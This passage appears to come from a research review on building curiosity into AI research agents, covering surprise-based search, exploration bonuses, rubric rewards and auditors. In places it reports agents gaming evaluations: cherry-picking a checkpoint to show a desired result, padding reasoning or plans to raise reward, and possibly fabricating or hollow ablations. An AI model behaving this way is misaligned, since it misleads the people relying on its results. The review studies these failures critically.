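Prediction error had an advantage in this game because the more complex events also have longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. So the bonus happened to lead from simple events to complex ones, an ordering that Levy and colleagues do not expect in richer environments. They also score hypotheses only on the latest events, which means the system can forget what it learned earlier. The case that it meets the fourth requirement is therefore weaker than the case for the first three.

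### Surprise as a guide to the next hypothesis

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to choosing its own questions. It receives a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose an experiment and a hypothesis about its outcome, write the code, run it and review the result. The system then looks for hypotheses whose results change the model's estimate of how likely they are to be true.

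To measure a belief, it asks GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, and asks another 30 times after showing it the results. If k of the first answers and m of the second are "true", the average belief moves as follows:

before = (1 + k) / 32

after = (1 + k + m) / 62

Suppose 24 answers are "true" before the experiment and 3 after it. The belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, and the system counts this as a surprise because the belief has crossed 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues also measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the search scores every surprise as 1 and everything else as 0.

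The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the experiments above it. To decide which branch to extend, the system gives each one a value:

value = surprises / visits + C × √(2 ln(parent's visits) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the system has rarely tried. If a parent has 20 visits and C is 1, a branch with 4 surprises in 10 visits scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17, while a branch with no surprises in 2 visits scores 0 + 1.73 = 1.73. The system therefore tries the second branch next. With C at zero, the search is greedy and stays with the first branch.

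Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than four other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, the greedy search did as well as the system's own search. They suspect that o4-mini repeats itself less, which would leave less repetition for a more sophisticated search to prevent.

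They also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in technical subjects to rate the hypotheses. About 67 per cent of the hypotheses that the system found by measuring changes in the model's belief also surprised the raters. When the search instead followed the model's own answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, the figure was 11 per cent. A measured change of belief is evidently a far better guide to what surprises people than the model's report of its own surprise, so an agent's statements may be a poor way to judge its curiosity. Raters found the hypotheses about equally interesting whichever reward had produced them.

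The method can fail to reward experiments that help explain why a result holds. Suppose the model already favours longer training as the cause of the three-point gain, with 20 "true" answers out of 30, and an ablation confirms it, raising the count to 30 out of 30. The belief rises from 0.66 to 0.82 without crossing 0.5, so the ablation gets no reward, although a scientist would want it in the report. The system would reward an ablation that overturned the favoured explanation, but it doesn't require a follow-up experiment to probe the mechanism. Its instructions to the agent that proposes experiments open with "You are a curious researcher" and encourage experiments that don't directly relate to the previous one, which is closer to what Berlyne called diversive curiosity than to specific curiosity.

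The system also chooses a branch by how surprising its results have been so far, not by calculating what it would learn from each possible experiment. It stores the results in the search tree and does not update the model's weights. Each hypothesis takes 75 seconds on average, which makes testing 500 of them practical. An agent that has to train a model for every test could not search this way.

The third partial success is an agent that controls a game character or a simulated robot arm. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 choose the more interesting image from each of many pairs, then trained a reward function on its choices. The agent seeks out interesting situations, then tries actions for which its prediction networks predict different results. On a desk with drawers, blocks and buttons, it handled the objects more often on average than agents driven by novelty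 or disagreement alone.

An ablation in the same work shows why the agent needs both rewards. In a game where it had to find a key and open a chest, the agent without the reward for disagreement often carried the key to the chest and stayed there, because standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting and opening the chest ended the episode. A research agent rewarded only for what is interesting might likewise linger over a puzzling result and never resolve it. Unlike the other two systems, Sancaktar and colleagues' agent stores what it learns in its weights, but GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting are fixed before exploration starts.

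### Learning within the context window

The strongest objection to this position is that language models already update as they work. Adding the result of the run without longer training to a model's context changes its forecasts for the remaining runs. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some describe it as an implicit form of Bayesian inference, in which the model's predictions come to reflect whichever explanation fits the examples so far. The agent's own observations improve its predictions even though its weights stay fixed.

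Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, with some limits. They argue that it fails the third because the agent still chooses actions based on the task reward and the examples in its context, rather than on where its predictions are likely to improve. They cite the finding by Engländer and colleagues that agents often see a solution and don't use it. They argue that in-context learning also fails the fourth requirement because the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

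They add that neither failure can be fixed by prompting or sampling differently, but that claim is too strong. Without changing the agent's weights, a scaffold could make it write down competing explanations, predict the result of each candidate run under each explanation, choose the run that best distinguishes them and save the conclusion to a file. WorldLLM, which they count as a success, also keeps its theories in a prompt. They accept that a system designed around in-context learning could become curious, so the remaining dispute is whether an ordinary agent would do these things without such a design.

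Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, worked out when in-context predictions can tell an agent what an experiment was worth. One of their rewards compares two forecasts of everything the agent observes later, one with a given result in the context and one with it hidden:

reward for a result = sum over later observations of log(probability with the result / probability without it)

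If seeing the ablation's result of 71.3 doubles the probability the model assigns to a later outcome, from 0.3 to 0.6, the ablation scores one bit for that outcome.

They proved that, in general, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always equals the true information gain on average. The mismatch arises in environments where one step alters the next. If the agent deletes the data filter and forgets to restore it, its result helps predict the next one simply because the filter is still missing, and the agent is rewarded as if it had learned something.

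The difficulty disappears when each outcome depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the environment. The reward then never exceeds the true information gain on average, and it approaches the true value as more observations follow. Ablations can meet this condition if the agent starts each one from the same saved version of the project. The run without longer training then comes out the same whether or not the run without the filter came first. Starting from the same version is careful experimental practice, and it also makes the value of an experiment easier to compute.

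Elmoznino and colleagues tested the reward on three problems, including the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, rewarding prediction error worked about as well as the other rewards. They then added an "evil" colour, which the game silently swapped for a random one before giving feedback. An agent trained on prediction error now did worse than random guessing, while agents trained on the team's reward, or on a form of learning progress, still found the code.

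The result supports both sides, because a frozen in-context learner can supply a sound signal for choosing experiments, but Elmoznino and colleagues had to train a separate policy to act on it. Their learners were also networks trained for each problem. They caution that large general models' predictions are often poorly calibrated, so the calculations may be wrong if they use a commercial model's predictions.

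### Whether the habit needs the machinery

Amayuelas and colleagues define a curious agent by what it computes rather than how it behaves, so an agent could run every ablation a good scientist would and still not count as curious. Suppose an agent has been trained to remove changes one at a time whenever several of them together produce a gain. It makes no forecasts and doesn't compare experiments, but a reader of its report still learns that longer training produced nearly all of the gain. This agent investigates unprompted, which is the behaviour that matters for research, so a disposition to seek explanations does not need the full architecture.

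A habit of removing one change at a time would serve the agent less well as projects grow. With forty changes instead of three, removing each one is impractical, and the agent needs to estimate which runs would be most informative. The habit would also mislead it when two changes overlap, unless something made it notice that the losses from the separate removals don't add up to the total gain. Prediction and updating help with both problems. Retention matters less in a small project, because the results of three ablations fit easily into one context.

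An agent can also predict, test and update without being curious about why a result holds. It will investigate whatever it has chosen to predict, even if that is only the running time of its jobs. Better prediction leads to an explanation of the 74.0 only if the agent also predicts cases where the rival explanations imply different results. General learning and memorisation would both produce 74.0 on the existing test set, so an agent could forecast that score perfectly without knowing which is the true explanation.

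A defender could answer that knowing why the accuracy rose just means being able to predict what would happen if the agent changed something. This answer has considerable merit, and the first requirement already includes predictions about the effects of actions. But it makes the agent's understanding depend entirely on which actions it can take and thinks of taking.

The theories that WorldLLM produced show that a theory can improve predictions without explaining the result. Levy and colleagues say they want theories that improve the model's predictions, not necessarily correct ones. Many of the accepted hypotheses were lists of examples, such as going to the water and then standing on the water. When the researchers reworded the game's messages to describe an object as "beneath you" instead of describing the player as standing on it, the hypotheses no longer helped to predict growth. A version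 of the model fine-tuned on the game's events had perfect accuracy before the rewording and kept some of its accuracy afterwards, without producing any theory.

Levy and colleagues think a stronger model and a preference for shorter hypotheses might produce more general theories, but shorter theories would not necessarily be true. In a run with a scripted Experimenter, one accepted hypothesis was that watering a cow or an elephant makes it grow, though only plants in the game grow when watered. The rule probably survived because it got the wording right for seeds and because the game doesn't let agents try to water animals, so no experiment could have contradicted it.

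## The case for training or requiring the habits directly

A chemist runs a blank sample beside the real one because the laboratory's protocol requires it, whether or not she is curious. Ablations could work the same way. Removing one change at a time is a procedure, so developers can write it into an agent's instructions, have a second agent check the work, or reward it in training. On this view, developers don't need to make the agent want an explanation.

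The obvious risk is that the agent meets the requirement without learning anything. Suppose a checklist requires an ablation of the new loss function (change C). A useful ablation would restore the old loss function and show that accuracy falls by only 0.1 points. If the agent instead deletes the new loss function without replacing it, the program can't learn, accuracy falls to chance, and the agent can report that the new loss function is essential. This experiment satisfies the checklist, but it provides zero bits of information because the agent could have predicted the result before the run.

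### Instructions and checklists

Agents will do some things they otherwise neglect when told to, such as opening the planted solution file. An instruction can also cover a whole project. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires an agent to record each hypothesis, test and piece of evidence, and how much the evidence changed its belief. A comparison agent that planned its work without the protocol spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol completed the full cycle from hypothesis to belief update.

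Anyone can check such a record for completeness, but the comparison partly measures how well each agent keeps records. The agent without the protocol may have changed its mind without writing it down, while the agent with the protocol could raise its stated belief from 0.6 to 0.7 after every test, whatever the result.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, went further and required the experiments themselves. Their system, XCIENTIST, uses a "validation contract" that lists the baseline, the components to vary and the outputs an agent must produce. Separate validators inspect the outputs before the project moves on. In one project, the system added a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, including a filter meant to exclude information the model already had. Removing the filter changed the average error by only 0.0019, so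 the system replaced it with a component that favoured new information. Removing the replacement raised the error by 0.0042. The final model reduced the average error from 1.588 to 1.556. The required ablation changed the design, as one run out of curiosity might have done.

A second project shows the limits of the method. XCIENTIST built a memory system for language models that answered questions better than its baseline (an F1 score of 0.391 against 0.306) while using 64 per cent less text. But some component tests were missing, so the records do not show which parts produced the gain. Wang and colleagues point out that a switch for disabling a component only makes an ablation possible. An agent could add the switch and mention it in the report without ever running the ablation.

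Longer and better instructions may not help much. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, gave agents published papers with one results figure removed and an hour to reproduce it by experiment. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over 24 rounds, using the earlier attempts and the judge's feedback each time. The final version required at least three repeats with error bars, the paper's real mechanism instead of a stand-in, and nearly the full hour of work. It did not perform meaningfully better than the original prompt. The rule about using the full hour is labelled "most-ignored" in the prompt because agents kept submitting with more than 40 minutes left.

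### Auditors that send work back

An auditor is a separate agent that examines the work and can block it, like the critic loops that repaired some of Agon's failures. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case in which an auditor called for the right control. Their system was studying how molecules on the surface of a copper–zinc alloy draw zinc to the surface or drive it away. The draft's main claim was that the shape of the surface determines which of these the molecule formate does. Formate favoured zinc at the surface on one copper surface (−0.43 electronvolts) and did the opposite on another (+0.14).

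The auditor noticed that the two calculations also differed in how densely formate covered the surface (0.19 and 0.08), and it triggered a new series with matched coverage. On the first surface, formate drew zinc out at every coverage tested. On the second, it drew zinc out at low coverage (−0.12 at a coverage of about 0.04), and the effect reversed only at higher coverage. The shape of the surface therefore sets the coverage at which the effect reverses. The research agent had not run this control on its own, and the control replaced a false explanation with a better one.

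This was a single project, and a human approved the computing time for the new series. In a separate test, MatHarness caught all four planted flaws and passed all four sound cases. A language model that had no tools and gave a single reply caught two flaws and passed none of the sound cases, but that is a weak baseline.

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that AI reviewers who read only the manuscript could not tell if an agent had made up every ablation in it. Access to the project's full record removes much of that problem. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), an auditor with the complete history found planted false claims with an F1 score of 0.965, where 1 would mean it found every false claim and flagged no true ones.

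A missing control is harder to find than a false claim because nothing in the record contradicts it, and a badly designed control is harder still. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports studies that Claude ran and GPT-6 Astra reviewed, in several cases over many rounds. The reviewer was reliable when recomputing results but not when interpreting them. Such an auditor would confirm that accuracy fell to chance without a loss function, but it might not object that the comparison was meaningless.

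An objection also has to lead to an experiment, not just to the caveats that Kirgis and colleagues saw. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system with a rebuttal agent that runs additional experiments in response to simulated peer review. The automated reviewer that supplied the comments gave higher scores afterward, as expected, and a second automated reviewer's acceptance rate also rose. The papers may have improved, or the system may have learned which experiments raise automated reviewers' ratings.

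### Rewards for how the agent did the research

Developers have to supply instructions and auditors for every project, whereas training could build the habit into the model's weights. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents will not reason scientifically until reasoning itself becomes a training target.

The usual method is a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model applies to the agent's work. In *DR Tulu* (2025), the judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and training raises the expected weighted total. For the image classifier, a rubric might have four equally weighted criteria: accuracy rose, the agent removed each change separately, it tested a rival explanation, and its report matches its logs. An agent that stops at 74.0 and reports honestly scores 0.5. Removing each of the three changes separately brings the score to 0.75, and testing for memorisation brings it to 1.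 The agent now earns reward for investigating even though accuracy stays the same, but it also earns reward for deleting the loss function unless the judge notices.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan, which gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning alone. The model in training saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded its plans against the criteria. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 per cent of goals. Across fields, the training brought relative gains of 12 to 22 per cent, and it carried over to fields outside the training data. But the reward covered only plans, so nothing in the training makes a model run an ablation it has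 proposed.

Other researchers grade the individual steps. *SCI-PRM* (2026) presents a model that scores each step of scientific reasoning, including tool use, between 0 and 1, given everything that came before. Developers can use the score as a training reward. *Dr.Credit* (2026) combines a rubric score for the final report with credit for the individual tool calls that helped meet the rubric's requirements. On four benchmarks, its agents beat the open systems they were compared with. Those agents search for sources and write reports but do not run experiments.

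### Faraday

Faraday, which Falck and colleagues presented in August 2026, comes closest to rewarding the conduct of experiments. It is a 27-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen3.6-27B that plans experiments and delegates the coding to Codex. It was trained on 242 missing figures from machine-learning papers and tested on another 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences. For each figure, it had a seventh of a graphics processor and a time limit of 30 minutes for most of the training, later raised to an hour.

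The reward works as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. Faraday never sees the rubric.
2. Codex, running GPT-5.5, acts as judge. It has ten minutes, the original figure, Faraday's code and the full log, and it can rerun the code.
3. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of five things: resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and integrity. The reward is their average.
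4. In the final stages of training, three judgments make up each reward, and the judge also estimates how much each of Faraday's turns contributed.

The first two scores reward agreement with a known study, and the other three reward conduct. Faraday attempts each task eight times, and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. The changes are largest at the turns that received the most credit. When Falck and colleagues removed the credit for individual turns, training collapsed after about 50 steps.

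Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks and 60 per cent of the test tasks. The second figure is more informative because Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks. Its average test score was 6 per cent above Claude's and 8 per cent above Codex's. The same kind of judge supplied both these scores and Faraday's reward, so it matters whether experts agree with that judge. Falck and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

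| Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 |
| Two human experts | 0.30 |
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 |
| Simpler judge, with one prompt for all tasks, and experts | 0.15 |

The judge is consistent, but it agrees only weakly with experts, who also disagree a good deal with one another. Agreement may be low because the researchers chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed. In a second study, experts who did not know which agent was which preferred Faraday in 29 of 41 comparisons. This study covered only attempts that the judge had placed well ahead, so it doesn't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

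Falck and colleagues do not count unrequested controls or diagnostics, but their examples show Faraday working more carefully than Codex. In one task, a network failed to learn to time its signals, and Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Codex, working alone, steered its network with favourable starting values and then picked a checkpoint that showed the desired result. In a task about predicting forces in materials, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt ran each once. Faraday also ran a robustness test that Codex left out.

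All of this may have been requested. The task prompt suggests running more repeats and checking the code, and the robustness test was part of the missing figure. Falck and colleagues also write that Faraday "has learned to value insights intrinsically". Their evidence is that its figures improved in steps during nine of its best attempts, although it could not see its score. This shows that a trained habit of revising work can continue without a reward, but an agent could have that habit without caring why a result holds.

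### Going through the motions

Rewarding a model for taking certain steps can lead it to take them when they serve no purpose. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which models trained on mathematics learned to add many correct but unnecessary steps, which raised their reward without making their answers more accurate. Goel and colleagues saw research plans grow much longer early in training, because a longer plan is likely to meet more criteria and AI judges tend to score longer text higher, so they set a strict length limit. A research agent rewarded for running ablations could likewise report twenty that had no chance of changing its conclusion.

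Rubrics can also reward the wrong response to a surprise. One of Faraday's rubrics concerns a paper in which a model forgets old facts as it learns new ones. The rubric gives full marks for effort to an agent that sees no forgetting, adjusts the learning rate or the length of training until forgetting appears, and then moves on to the next experiment. That is sensible if the first attempt contained a mistake. But the missing effect might have shown that the paper's result depends on a narrow range of settings, and an agent that simply tunes until the effect appears would miss this. The same rubric also gives credit for reporting a discrepancy honestly, so the incentive is mixed.

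Developers can make empty compliance harder. Faraday never saw its rubric, so it could not tailor its writing to it, and its judge could rerun the code. Developers can also grade the agent's reasoning before the experiment. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark based on chemical reactions, gives an agent up to two points for predicting the result of a proposed experiment under each candidate mechanism. An agent about to delete the loss function would have to predict a collapse whether or not the new function was better than the old one, which would show that the ablation was useless. An agent could still invent differences between the predictions, but the judge could check those predictions against the result.

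### The odd result that no list contains

Critics object that a list covers only what its writer foresaw. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the right reward for an investigation changes as findings come in. For example, a system rewarded when simulation and experiment agree may discard a material that performs far worse in the laboratory than in simulation, although the mismatch could have helped it improve the simulation. In the classifier project, no criterion mentions near-copies in the test set, so an agent that stopped to examine them would gain nothing and might lose marks for wasting its budget.

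Defenders can reply that the list doesn't have to be fixed. Faraday faced a different hidden rubric for every figure, and the rubrics in *DR Tulu* evolve during training. An agent can't memorise hundreds of lists it never sees, so the easiest way to score well may be a general habit of checking. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, the blogger shash42 goes further and argues that training on varied scientific problems would encourage curiosity itself, because large and diverse training tends to produce whatever capabilities the task demands. The blogger concedes that it is unclear what such training would look like. The critics' paper also gives the defenders some support, since it observes that people don't question their results spontaneously either and have to learn to.

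Some evidence suggests that these habits transfer. Faraday improved in sciences it had not trained on. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small model trained with rubrics on 1,000 to 3,000 examples outperformed models trained on 16,000 to 90,000, including on expert reasoning tests that were not research tasks. But these studies measured scores on set tasks, not whether an agent followed up on something odd.

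Falck and colleagues came closer with 20 altered tasks, half of which changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday beat Codex on 19 of the 20. This result is hard to interpret because many of the reversed claims are probably false, such as the claim that a well-known correction in the Adam training method is unnecessary. Faraday may have scored well by reporting that these claims failed, or by finding settings in which they seemed to hold. Also, no one had checked the judge against experts on such tasks.

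Rubrics drawn from published papers will also rarely mention a strange result that someone spent a week investigating, because, as shash42 notes, papers leave out most of the trial and error behind them. Developers could instead plant oddities in the training tasks, such as near-copies or a mislabelled unit, and reward agents that explain them without having been warned.

### Reliable but not unprompted

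If this kind of training succeeded, users could expect ablations in every report that needed them, which may be all that most users want. The behaviour would still not be unprompted in the strict sense, because something outside the agent would have prompted it. With a checklist, the request is in the agent's context, and with an auditor, it comes from another part of the system instead of the user. A trained agent runs ablations without being asked, and an observer could not tell it from a curious one, but it learned to run them because a grading rule rewarded doing so.

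The distinction matters in practice only for experiments that the grading never covered. If an agent rewarded only for ablations also searched a test set for near-copies, that search would count as unprompted because no rule required it. The rewards in character training and exploration bonuses aren't tied to specific experiments. Their defenders hope this will lead the agent to run experiments beyond those on any list, while defenders of direct training accept a narrower habit because they can specify and check it.

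## Do exploration bonuses for language models lead to inquiry?

Several teams have now trained language models with exploration bonuses, and their results give some evidence about whether a bonus makes an agent investigate. Most of these teams wanted only to stop reinforcement learning from making a model's answers too similar.

### How rewarding right answers narrows a model

Many language models learn mathematics by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the right answers more likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, scores each answer against the others for the same problem:

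score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets six right, five by algebra and one by a geometric argument. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training therefore strengthens the algebra five times and the geometry once. After enough rounds the model may stop trying geometry, and training can't reward a method the model never tries. Hu and colleagues add that the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because all the scores are then zero.

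Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, measured the narrowing with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in one of every ten attempts on average has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@16 of 81 per cent. They gave 60 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, to three models, with up to 640 attempts per problem: a base model, a version also trained on written solutions, and a version then trained further with reinforcement learning. Training on written solutions raised pass@k considerably. Reinforcement learning did not raise it further, although it is known to improve pass@1, and it greatly reduced the variety of answers. The third model also left more problems unsolved after all its attempts than the second did.

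The same process could remove ablations from a research agent's behaviour, since nothing in training preserves an occasional run that doesn't change the reward. A bonus that kept rare behaviour from disappearing would then be useful even if it were unrelated to explanations.

### Rewarding answers the model found unlikely

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), first tried applying the count bonus from video games to text by counting how often the model had reasoned in a similar way. For each answer, they took a list of numbers from the model's last layer, reduced it to a short code, and gave a larger bonus if the code was rare. This failed because most answers had the same code or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

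They replaced the count with a measure of how improbable the model found its own answer:

b = −(average log-probability of the words in the answer)

total reward = r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × b)

Here r is the task reward, ω is the bonus weight, and α is a scaling factor. The clipping ratio κ limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward. The table assumes that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, ω is 1, κ is 3 and α is 0.5.

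| Answer | b | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Right, unusual | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.8 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

A b of 0.2 means the model typically gave a word a probability of about 82 per cent, and a b of 0.8 means about 45 per cent. Without the limit, the unusual answers would have earned a bonus of 0.40. Dai and colleagues themselves set α to 1 for this bonus, which doubles the bonus for the familiar answers and leaves the bonus for the unusual ones at the limit.

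The bonus is at most a third of the task reward, so the model is always penalized for a wrong answer, however original it is. The bonus also makes the penalty largest for confident mistakes. In ordinary training, the model's confidence gradually stopped tracking whether it was right, which Dai and colleagues call calibration collapse. With the bonus, the model remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones throughout training.

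Their second bonus comes from the critic, a part of the training system that predicts the reward for an unfinished answer. They gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random sample of past answers, and used the spread of the predictions as the bonus. If four heads all predict 0.6, the bonus before scaling is zero, and if they predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it is 0.22. The predictions differ most for answers unlike those the heads were trained on. Dai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the spread approaches a count bonus as data accumulate. In training, the spread fell steadily as the model kept producing similar answers.

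Both bonuses improved a model with four billion parameters.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of four mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20.8 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with bonus for unlikely answers | 23.3 | 23.5 | 50.6 |
| PPO, a method with a critic | 17.8 | 17.5 | 46.5 |
| PPO with four heads | 21.5 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with sixteen heads | 20.5 | 20.0 | 48.6 |

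Dai and colleagues summarise the gain on the AIME as about 3 points. Each year's contest has 30 problems, so this is about one more problem solved, averaged over 16 attempts. This small gain is plausible because both bonuses moved the scores in the same direction, but the results table has no margins of error.

The bonus for unlikely answers helped only when Dai and colleagues phased it out. With a constant weight, the average score over the four tests was 48.2 per cent, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then dropped it abruptly. This makes sense for mathematics, where the model should search widely and then settle on what works. But it means the bonus was a temporary aid to training, and nobody intended the finished model to keep seeking the unfamiliar.

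### Consistency, distance and novelty

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, raises the question of what should count as novelty for a language model. The methods it groups under intrinsic motivation differ even in whether they reward uncertainty. CDE rewards a model for answers it is unsure of, while INTUITOR uses the model's certainty as the only reward.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, combine both ideas in a system called CoVo, which needs no answer key. The model solves a problem several times, and the system collects the different final answers. At each step of a solution, the system checks which of those answers the model would be most likely to give if it stopped there. Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the most likely. Volatility is the number of the last step at which another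 answer is the most likely, divided by the total number of steps. If a solution has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is the most likely at steps 0 and 4, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.4.

In the CoVo paper's data, correct solutions tended to settle on their answers earlier than wrong ones, so CoVo rewards high consistency and low volatility. It also adds a curiosity bonus for steps to which the model assigned low probability, which keeps the answers varied enough to compare. Trained without an answer key, one small Llama model scored 51.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8 per cent for GRPO, which used the correct answers.

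CoVo's main reward could harm research. An agent that decided at once that longer training had taught the classifier something general, and never considered memorisation, would be perfectly consistent. The curiosity bonus might lead it to other explanations, but the main reward would favour solutions in which it kept to one.

ExTra, the system that Hu and colleagues built, does use right answers. It converts each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with other solutions to the same problem:

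b = 1 − similarity to the closest other solution, if the answer is right

b = 0, if the answer is wrong

A correct solution with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest neighbour earns 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.4. Hu and colleagues computed the embeddings with a separate model and kept the distances instead of sorting answers under codes. These two choices may explain why their measure worked when the counts in CDE failed.

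On six mathematics tests, this bonus alone raised a small Qwen model's pass@1 by 4.0 points and its pass@16 by 4.2. The full system, which also restarts hard problems from a promising partial solution, raised pass@1 from 47.1 to 52.0 per cent and pass@16 from 66.4 to 73.2. It picks the partial solution about which the model was least uncertain, so this part of the method returns the model to familiar reasoning. With another base model, the gains were smaller, at 1.0 and 2.6 points.

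| System | Main reward | What earns the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| CDE, unlikely answers | Right answer | An answer the model itself found improbable |
| CDE, several heads | Right answer | Disagreement among forecasts of the reward |
| CoVo | Reasoning that settles early on its own answer | A next step the model found improbable |
| ExTra | Right answer | A right solution unlike the others |

### A routine ablation and an odd sentence

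Amayuelas and colleagues object that CDE and CoVo compute their bonuses from the model's own output. That output can be uncertain for reasons unrelated to how much information the model has about the world. Neither bonus requires the agent to predict how its environment will respond.

In the classifier project, the obvious plan is "Repeat the run without longer training". Any model trained on machine-learning papers could easily predict this sentence, so its b might be 0.2. "Let us excise the protracted schedule and behold what endures" describes the same experiment, but its b might be 0.8. If both reports earned the full task reward, the odd wording would receive a bonus of 0.33 and the plain wording 0.10. Stating the result plainly would not raise the bonus much either, because once the log shows 71.3, the sentence "accuracy fell to 71.3" is also easy to predict, even if nobody expected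 that figure.

ExTra largely avoids rewarding odd wording, because two sentences with the same meaning should have similar embeddings. But plans to remove A, remove B and remove C also closely resemble one another, so an agent would receive only a small bonus for the second and third ablations, even though the comparison needs all three.

The objection is weakest against the bonus based on disagreement among the critic's heads. The heads predict a grade that comes from outside the model, so their disagreement concerns something other than wording. But they predict only the grade, so if every head correctly predicted that an unexplained result of 74.0 would earn full marks, the bonus would be zero.

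Defenders of CDE could also point to calibration. An agent that is equally confident in its right and wrong explanations has no sign of the knowledge gap that is supposed to prompt curiosity. A bonus that keeps confidence in line with correctness might therefore help an agent recognise that it doesn't know why a result holds. This is a good argument for the bonus, but Dai and colleagues measured confidence only in answers to mathematics problems. An agent that recognises a gap may also report it as a caveat without investigating it.

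### Bonuses for using tools and learning from them

Other recent work gives the bonus for the model's interactions with its environment instead of its text. The simplest version rewards the agent for using a tool. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for right answers reached through successful tool calls, using agents that answer questions about images. The agents quickly came to depend on their tools, but raising tool use to 100 per cent improved accuracy only marginally. A curiosity reward that encouraged tool use when the agent was neglecting it showed the same trend. A bonus for each ablation could similarly lead an agent to run many ablations that yield few insights.

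*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) comes much closer to rewarding an explanation. The agent questions its environment over many turns and receives a reward when a reply raises its belief in the correct concept. In the classifier project, an agent that thought A, B and C equally likely would be rewarded for the ablation that raised its belief in B from one third to nearly one. An odd phrasing would receive no reward unless it produced a more informative reply.

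This method needs a known right answer, so developers can use it only in training tasks where they have planted the cause. It also ignores drops in the agent's belief in that answer, to avoid punishing a temporary loss of confidence. As a result, an agent whose belief rose, fell and rose again could be rewarded twice for the same gain.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) takes the opposite approach and penalizes the agent for learning nothing. Whenever the environment returns a message the agent has already seen in the same attempt, the agent loses one fortieth of the reward for success, so it loses an eighth after five repeated messages. The agent can't avoid the penalty by changing its wording, because the penalty depends on the environment's reply.

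They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and handles household objects, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. To isolate the penalty's effect, they trained two ALFWorld agents for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without but otherwise identical in settings, and tested both in 128 games with familiar scenes and 128 with new ones.

| Share (%) | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
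|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier message | 59.3 | 37.0 | 61.8 | 36.6 |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 43.5 | 67.4 | 40.4 | 67.1 |
| Games in which the agent saw the object it needed | 76.6 | 87.5 | 64.8 | 85.9 |

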